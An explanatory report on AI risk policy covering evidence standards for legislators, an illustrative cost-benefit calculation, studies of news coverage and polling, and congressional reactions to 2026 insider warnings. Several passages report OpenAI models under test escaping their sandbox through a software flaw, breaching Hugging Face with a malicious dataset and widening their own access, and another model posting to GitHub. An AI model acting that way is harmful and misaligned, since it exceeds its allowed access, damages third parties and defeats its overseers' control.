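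Both papers also use cases in which the warnings came true. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 would support the opposite conclusion. It required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and Parliament did not drop the walking escort for light motor cars until 1896.

### What the middle positions ask of legislators

Newsom commissioned the California report when he vetoed SB 1047. The report keeps Casado's test and recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, but it accepts a much wider range of evidence. Besides observed harm, it counts historical comparisons, simulations, and tests in which researchers try to make a system misbehave. It notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

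They also doubt that waiting does little harm. Researchers warned in the 1970s that computer networks were insecure, when few machines were connected and changes would have been easy. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program infected 5% to 10% of the computers on the internet within a day. By the time the network went commercial, its weaknesses were too deeply embedded to remove.

The report endorses no bill, but its recommendations are specific enough to guide one. A law that followed them would require developers to publish information about their training data, safety practices, security and pre-release testing. It would also protect whistleblowers and independent researchers who test models, and set up a system for reporting cases of harm, as regulators do for medicines. Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's three leaders, and Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had signed the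 2024 article that Casper and his coauthors criticized. That article asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, so the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mostly over which duties are light enough to impose now.

The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work or do harm, but waiting may leave society exposed. Casper and Kapoor, who disagree about much of this, both belonged to the report's writing group. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it does give a reason not to expect evidence to settle everything. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, AI companies would still not bear the full cost of harm to other people, and they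 would still face pressure to release products quickly.

In February 2026 the report, which used evidence published before December 2025, said that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In July, in one of that summer's break-outs, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a security test they were taking. A UN scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio reported on the incident in September. He said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because the February report counted an event as a loss of control only if there was no clear path to regaining it, and people did stop the intrusion. The panel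 asked whether humans could reliably direct or stop the system. Still, events complicated the February finding about five months after a legislator could first have relied on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position has shifted somewhat since 2024. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, first set out their view at length, comparing AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan chart current positions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and organizational habits. Many AI executives and some of their harshest critics take only the power seriously, while defenders of existing professions and institutions take only the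 obstacles seriously. Kapoor and his coauthors want more work from people who take both seriously.

They favor a broad set of defenses and call resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so controls on a few developers would not be enough. For a legislator, this suggests spending on stronger infrastructure and on public bodies able to respond to new threats, reforming slow institutions such as the clinical trial system, and funding measurement. The authors plan regular tests of whether AI can do AI research by itself, as an early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced.

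Resilience helps even if the feared AI disaster never comes, since a hospital with better defenses is also safer from ordinary criminals. But some of the harms in dispute, extinction above all, would leave nobody to recover. There is wider agreement on the need for information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, also calls on policymakers to get more transparency and reporting from leading developers.

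### A calculation with invented numbers

A legislator can sometimes decide without knowing exactly how likely a harm is. Suppose that a rule would cost $1 billion and that it would cut a possible $500 billion harm by a fifth. These figures are illustrative. If the harm was going to happen, the rule would save $100 billion. It therefore pays for itself if the probability of the harm is more than 1 in 100:

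break-even probability = cost of the rule ÷ (size of the harm × share prevented) = 1 ÷ (500 × 0.2) = 1%

The legislator now needs to know only whether the probability is above 1%, not its exact value. Suppose expert estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, a narrower range than many real estimates of AI catastrophe.

| Probability of the harm | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | –$0.9 billion |
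| 1% | $1 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $10 billion | +$9 billion |

The experts' estimates fall on both sides of the 1% break-even point, but one mistake costs more than the other. Passing the rule when the optimist is right wastes $0.9 billion, and rejecting it when the pessimist is right loses $9 billion. The rule is therefore worth passing if the legislator thinks there is more than a 1-in-11 chance that the pessimist is right. A legislator who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average of their estimates, about 5%, which favors the rule. The geometric mean, which some people use for numbers that differ by large multiples, is exactly 1%, so it favors neither passing nor rejecting the rule.

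If an analyst has no accepted probability and leaves that line blank, the benefits add up to zero and the rule's costs exceed its benefits by $1 billion. The result would be the same if the harm were a thousand times larger. In practice the analyst has treated the probability as zero, which is lower than any expert's estimate in the example and has no more data behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to uncalibrated numbers applies to zero as much as to 10%.

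A law can be justified at a lower probability of harm if the harm is permanent. Countries can rebuild after a $500 billion loss, as they do after wars and earthquakes. If the harm is permanent and the legislator values it at $5 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.1%, and the law is worth its cost even by the most optimistic expert's estimate.

Waiting is also more dangerous when the harm would be permanent. If, on the original figures, the two experts are equally likely to be right, passing the rule today is worth $4.05 billion on average. If a year of compulsory reporting would show which expert is right, waiting that year and then passing the rule only if the pessimist is right is worth $4.5 billion, because the legislator avoids paying for a useless rule. The information is therefore worth up to $450 million, which is a reason for even people who want to wait to support reporting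 duties. But if more than 9% of the total danger falls within that year, it is better to act at once. Legislators could at least learn something useful from a repairable harm that happened during the wait, but after a permanent one they might not have the chance.

The method depends on estimates of the rule's effectiveness and cost, which are uncertain, as is the probability of harm. If the rule prevents 2% of the harm instead of 20%, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is limited, so an error of that size is quite possible. If the rule does prevent 20% of the harm but also delays medicines worth $20 billion, the break-even probability rises to 21%.

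The probability and the damage must also describe the same event. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Multiplying that probability by $500 billion would be a mistake, because the $500 billion is the damage from a different disaster.

Weighing harms by their probability can fail when the harms are very large. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any rule, however expensive. The same reasoning would justify both banning advanced AI, because it might kill everyone, and rushing to build it, because it might stop a pandemic that would. Legislators can avoid this only by asking for some evidence of a mechanism and by comparing a rule, including the dangers it creates, with its alternatives.

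Like the Lords committee's scale, a dollar figure hardly reflects harms such as discrimination. Courts do not consider whether protecting people from wrongful arrest is profitable.

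## How news coverage ranks AI risks and what it does to public concern

Most people cannot check claims about AI against their own experience. About half of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and very few people have watched a researcher test what a model will do. Much of what they know about AI's dangers probably comes from the news. Several research teams have counted what the articles contain, and their results do not fit either of two criticisms of the coverage very well. Some critics say reporters repeat the industry's promises, while others, many of them computer scientists, say reporters are obsessed with killer robots.

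### Which risks get reported

The largest count is in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers collected English-language news articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, then used the language model GPT-4o to pick out those that described a negative effect of AI and summarize each effect. This left 16,312 articles from 157 outlets in 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the effects into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article could fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

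| Category | What it includes | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, election deception, damage to journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, mental health, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, AI working against human interests | 7.2% |
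| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining for chip materials | 1.9% |

Extinction and loss of control appeared in about 7% of articles, while economic harm appeared in a quarter. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%).

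The ranking depends partly on how the researchers defined the categories. They counted instructions for biological weapons, the danger that Dario Amodei stressed to the Senate in 2023, as content safety, in the same group as sexual deepfakes, so the figures give no total for catastrophic risk. They also left out six of their twelve categories, including system failures and the concentration of power, because GPT-4o missed too many of the examples that human coders had found. GPT-4o put about 15% of the hand-sorted effects in a plainly wrong category. With that error rate, the gap between content safety and existential risk is too small to mean much, but the errors could hardly explain the gap between 7% and 50%.

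*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, looks more closely at six countries. It sorts 12,385 articles from the same period into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o agreed with the human coders much better this time. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common category in the United States (37.3% of articles) and South Africa (44.6%), while misuse by malicious people was the most common in Australia (38.6%) and Israel (34.9%). Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which 20% of the American articles mentioned. Because that category also includes ordinary malfunctions, the 20% can't be compared with the 7% in the larger study.

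They also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check. Discrimination or toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 24.9% in left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots that favored leftists and about Google's Gemini, which drew the American founders as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color and about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because of a false face recognition match. Two legislators could therefore agree that AI bias is an established harm but want quite different laws.

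The outlets also covered safety differently, with left-leaning ones reporting that people could easily get around ChatGPT's guardrails and right-leaning ones reporting that AI might wipe out humanity. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets, so a few outlets that published often may account for much of the pattern.

### Hype and doom

Both studies pool nearly three years of coverage, which hides any change over time. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842. Software that tags the kind of situation a sentence describes found language about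 danger, deception or crime in 37.7% of articles before the release and 44.8% after it.

Two people then read 400 of the sentences with such language, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found a similar rise. Much of the increase came from specific, familiar abuses, such as email fraud and cheating on exams. Sentences about vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the later sample.

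Hype was rare in the one study that looked for it systematically. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three graduate students code 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Few articles made grandiose promises, and more described AI as falling short of earlier promises. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The Journal was the most favorable and the Post the most critical. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, and a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

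However, the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, a quiet year that ended months before ChatGPT appeared. Almost none used terms such as "superintelligence", and those that did tended to criticize the terms. These figures are therefore not a reliable guide to the coverage that legislators read today.

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reviews older research and is more critical of the coverage. He cites a 2018 study in which nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement, and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive evaluations and an economic framing. He disagrees with Vicsek and her coauthors partly over what counts as hype. They looked for extravagant language, whereas he objects to reporters taking companies' claims at face value, which they can do even in sober prose.

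João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo covered AI from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three papers treated AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain, and compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this sense of inevitability has served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist how the companies deploy AI. If he is right, such coverage would make rules for AI's use look sensible to legislators and a ban look naive, whichever risks the articles mention.

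None of these samples goes past October 2024, so they miss the coverage of AI agents breaking out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 and of a company insider's resignation that September. The share of articles on existential risk has probably risen since then, but the published counts don't show by how much.

### Whom reporters quote

Vicsek and her coauthors also recorded the sources in each article. Three quarters of the articles quoted someone from a company, while only eight quoted an activist. Many quoted several kinds of people, so they appear in more than one row of the table.

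| Articles that quoted | Number | Mostly about costs | Mostly about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from companies | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Experts outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| Officials and politicians | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Activists | 8 | 88% | 13% |

Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly described its benefits, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with such a stake. University researchers who described their own systems counted as having a stake, which helps explain why experts outside companies were not much more critical than people inside them.

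These figures do not prove that quoting vendors makes an article favorable. Reporters go to the vendor for a product launch and to critics for a story about a biased system, so the subject may explain both the sources and the tone. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. At the New York Times, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasized costs, compared with 7% at the Wall Street Journal.

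Other research suggests that much of the commentary comes from a small group. In the 2018 British study that Nielsen cites, a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a study of three decades of American and British coverage in which ten scholars received 70% of the space given to AI experts, and only 6% of the experts were women. They found that articles published after ChatGPT's release devoted a larger share of their sentences to statements and to leaders, such as chief executives and heads of government. The table has no separate row for people harmed by an AI system, though readers may respond to their stories quite differently.

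### The distraction claim

The argument over which risks deserve coverage became bitter in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it.

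Researchers and campaigners who worked on present harms objected that talk of an AI doomsday was a distraction. Timnit Gebru argued this at a human rights conference in June. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch called for attention to known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. Later that month the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race to build one and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion of rules.

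In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb and colleagues, 2022), experts interviewed before ChatGPT existed already worried that stories of superintelligence drew attention from more pressing issues. The complaint spread quickly to legislatures. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords committee that graded AI risks also warned policymakers not to let fears for human existence distract them from more immediate issues. The same article argues that both sides of the debate overlook the global South, where AI-driven misinformation may do far more damage than in rich countries. More recently, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) made the same criticism of two publications from that year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

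In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies directly to Nature, relying on the principle behind the break-even calculation, that a worse disaster deserves attention at lower odds. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. His principle is a reason to take extinction seriously, but it does not show that doing so takes nothing away from work on other risks. Price admits that time and money are finite and recommends that the same community work on both kinds of risk.

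Swoboda and colleagues restated the claim as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets AI companies turn public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write bills about AI that does not exist yet. The second is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harms AI does today. Together, the premises imply that talk of existential risk distracts from those harms, so a critic must reject one of them.

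They dispute both premises. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than warnings of extinction do. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down. AI companies do not seem to steer discussion toward future risks either. Google's chief executive publicly called the Gemini images unacceptable, and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety concerns to regulators. Among politicians, Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks and signed several on deepfakes. Against the second premise, they argue that attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another, and point out that web searches about AI ethics held steady or grew.

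The causal objections are the strongest part of the reply by Swoboda and colleagues, because the critics of 2023 offered little evidence that talk of extinction had produced the effects they disliked. The examples of continued work on present harms are weaker. They show that this work did not stop, but nobody knows how many deepfake laws or ethics grants there would have been without the extinction debate. Swoboda and colleagues also concede some real tradeoffs. For instance, removing bias from training data helps with today's harms but may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Risto Uuk, a coauthor of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter.

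### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether narratives about existential risk from AI distract individual readers from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran in 2024, each with different participants. The first, on February 1, had 3,000 Americans; the second, on May 21, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, on June 13, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which limits their ability to choose hypotheses to suit the results.

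Each experiment had four groups of participants. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI's catastrophic risks, one on immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one on AI's benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. In the first two experiments they rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, and in the third they rated all of them.

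The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing many hypotheses. A dash means the article reports no such result.

| Rating (scale) | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability of causing existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
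| Capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | –0.42 | +0.11 |

Catastrophic headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Most ratings of immediate harm rose slightly, though they should have fallen if the headlines had also distracted people. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and is the best evidence for distraction in the data. The drop did not recur in the June experiment, which was larger and collected more ratings from each person. A rough calculation from the published P value puts the June effect between –0.2 and +0.4 points, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely for Americans.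 The June experiment did not include any Britons, who made up half of the participants in May.

Whichever headlines participants saw, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because a catastrophe for the whole species should score higher than biased software. Some participants may have read "impact" as something like "importance to me", and many may have given everything a high score.

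The study's title is a little stronger than its results. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones, which is a fair reading. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and calls the distraction claim untrue. But the study's participants saw five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards. Months of alarming coverage might have a different effect, and so might coverage that replaced other news instead of adding to it.

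### Committees, funders and newsrooms

Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but a committee that spends a morning on extinction has less time for hiring software, and foundations and editors have limited money and reporters. The critics of 2023 were mostly worried about institutions like these. Hearings on discrimination could disappear even if every voter remained as concerned about it as before. Fear of extinction could also draw attention to other harms, if it leads a committee to hold a hearing on AI and a witness uses it to talk about wrongful arrests.

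The data already exist to test whether newspapers run fewer stories on discrimination when they run more on extinction. Allaham and colleagues analyzed 16,312 articles from before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, but their published figures give only one total for the whole period. The test would require sorting the articles by outlet and week.

Any such test must count the number of articles on each risk as well as its share of coverage. Suppose that a newspaper runs 20 articles a month on AI risks, 10 of them about discrimination, and a year later runs 50, of which 15 are about discrimination. Discrimination has fallen from 50% of the coverage to 30%, which a critic would call distraction, even though the number of articles about it has risen by half. Numbers from one newspaper cannot show whether there would have been still more without the extinction stories. Researchers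 would need a comparison, such as outlets that mostly ignored the 2023 warnings.

To study committees, a researcher could list every hearing on AI over several years and code the witnesses' statements and members' questions by risk. The researcher could then compare committees that took up extinction with similar ones that did not, before and after 2023. Informal work matters too, since staff may spend months on a bill that never gets a hearing. To study funders, the researcher would follow the same foundation or agency over time. Money has been diverted if a foundation closed its fairness program to open a safety program, but not if a donor who had never supported research on bias began funding AI safety in 2023.

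### Which risks the public ranks highest

General concern about AI among American adults has changed little since August 2023. In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of 3,488 adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, though it is still rising among adults under 30.

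The jump came in the same months in which Ryazanov and colleagues found more emphasis on danger in the news, and in which scientists and executives signed the extinction statement. Millions of people also first tried a chatbot in those months, or learned that their children or colleagues had, and the polls cannot separate these possible causes. More recently, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning it to about its 2023 level (Gallup, 2026).

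Pollsters ask about job loss more consistently than any other fear about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 71% of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and Coinlive reports that 64% named job loss as a fear, 56% dependence on AI for thinking, and 52% misinformation. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

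A poll reported early in 2026 in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* produced a different order. When asked for their biggest concern as AI improves, 29% of respondents chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss. A fear can rank high only if the pollster offers it as an answer. Respondents worried about the power supply had to split between two answers, while those worried about work had only one, so electricity's lead over jobs is probably real. Anthropic's survey let people name job loss along with other fears, so its 64% is compatible with the 21% here.

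The electricity result contrasts sharply with the news counts, in which environmental harm of any kind appeared in fewer than 2% of articles. Reporters may have covered data centers more after October 2024, or people may have learned about them from their utility bills and neighbors. Either way, the older rankings of news coverage are a poor guide to what worries voters now.

Neither extinction nor loss of control is among the leading answers in either poll. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed ranked AI systems with dangerous capabilities first. But the lists do overlap. The experts gave only five risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years even with sensible precautions, and two of these were environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment. The other three were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration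 of power.

Some campaigners have adjusted their message to the public's priorities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for organizations that try to raise public engagement with AI, argued that warnings of extinction had not mobilized people for long. Their message tests suggested that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They need messages that work, so they have reason to test honestly but also to favor dramatic results. They wrote in November 2025, before the political upheavals of 2026.

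Coinlive reports that 71% of respondents to Anthropic's survey wanted government involved in overseeing AI, and that only 15% trusted AI companies to steer the technology. But a 2026 CBS News poll found that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately. Majorities of every age group and education level shared this doubt, as did Democrats and independents, while Republicans were divided.

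## How warnings from company insiders changed the debate in 2026

Americans were about as worried about AI in June 2026 as in August 2023, but members of Congress changed their minds quickly. In September 2026, within days of one researcher's resignation, dozens of them called for action against a danger that senior officials had dismissed the year before.

### What officials said in 2025

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said the most aggressive demands for rules very often came from companies that already dominated the market, and that governments should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the company requesting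 it.

David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI "czar", directed this suspicion at Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's admiring article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him from a May 2025 podcast, where he called job loss and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) "legitimate things to worry about" but said people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that he wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a regulated industry steers the rules to its own benefit. Sacks held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

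Both men objected to the state of the evidence and, above all, to the companies' motives, but neither argued that loss of control was impossible. Those objections became weaker in 2026, when AI systems caused incidents that anyone could investigate and someone who had given up a stake in one of the companies issued a warning.

### From the April roundtable to the July breach

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. According to the Associated Press, the discussion began with members' separate worries, such as federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots, AI-made pornography of real people, and models that might refuse a military order on moral grounds. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one guest's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

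Many members also worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it was so good at hacking. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He then urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people needed to know much more about how the models worked. A Republican had therefore asked about extinction in committee before that summer's break-outs and resignations.

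The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began inside OpenAI. In July, OpenAI was using an internal exam called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack, and had lowered their safeguards for the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. OpenAI later said the models became "hyperfocused" on obtaining the exam's solution. They found an unknown flaw in another vendor's software and used it to get out of the sandbox, the sealed test environment, and onto the open internet.

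The intrusion into Hugging Face started with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processes data. The agents then gave themselves wider access and moved through the company's internal systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on July 21, a day after it described another unreleased model that left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

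Skeptics saw the breach as a security lapse. *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), an October editorial in The Korea Times, attributed the year's incidents mainly to flaws in oversight and engineering that better sandboxes and continuous monitoring could fix. The breach is indeed poor evidence of how OpenAI's ordinary products behave, because the company had lowered the safeguards. But the models did pursue a goal by means their makers did not intend, as people who worry about loss of control predict capable systems will. A better sandbox might have stopped the models without changing what they tried to do.

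The breach had political effects before September. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported new calls to restrict AI within two days of OpenAI's admission. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Six House members from both parties proposed outside security audits the same month. These events caused less alarm than Jacob Coxon's resignation did later.

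### Coxon's resignation and the reaction in Congress

Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the post had passed 150 million views.

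The researcher's argument was narrower than the headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate under competition, not fake, because researchers see the hazards but keep working in the belief that a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would eventually force it to. His greatest concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

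Coxon's colleagues backed him within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as their makers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the Commerce Department's AI center, also supported Coxon and saw a meaningful risk in the recent progress.

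Hubinger added a qualification that much of the coverage left out. NDTV quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low" and that he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members who called for urgent action that week, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee, a panel that Congress creates for one subject. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing and promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the warnings "scary stuff" on a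 television talk show.

Sam Silverman, a communications adviser, said, "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher," in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Researchers had often testified before, and a Senate subcommittee had heard former AI company employees in 2024. But few members of Congress sit on any one subcommittee, and most members very likely saw a post with over 100 million views.

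House Republican leaders showed no such urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centers. Many Democrats spoke of taking up AI in 2027 if they won.

### The case for believing insiders

The argument for believing Coxon and his colleagues is that they know the systems, including unreleased ones that no legislator has seen, and that they lose money by speaking. Their knowledge makes them more likely to be right, while the financial loss makes it more likely that they mean what they say. Sincere people can still be wrong, so the loss is little reason to believe them without the knowledge.

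Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) draws on months of conversations with dozens of people inside AI companies, whom its reporters found increasingly frightened. It concludes that it would be reckless not to take these people seriously, since they see models before the public does, but it also calls their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

The Washington Post's editorial board disputed this premise in an editorial quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*. The board wrote that AI developers have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become" and cannot foresee how society will adapt. Jeff Bezos, who owns the Post, cofounded an AI company in 2025, but the objection does not depend on who made it. Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they all depend on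 untestable assumptions about how it would happen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction. They concluded that all three require human action and that anyone attempting them would face serious obstacles, though they could not rule extinction out.

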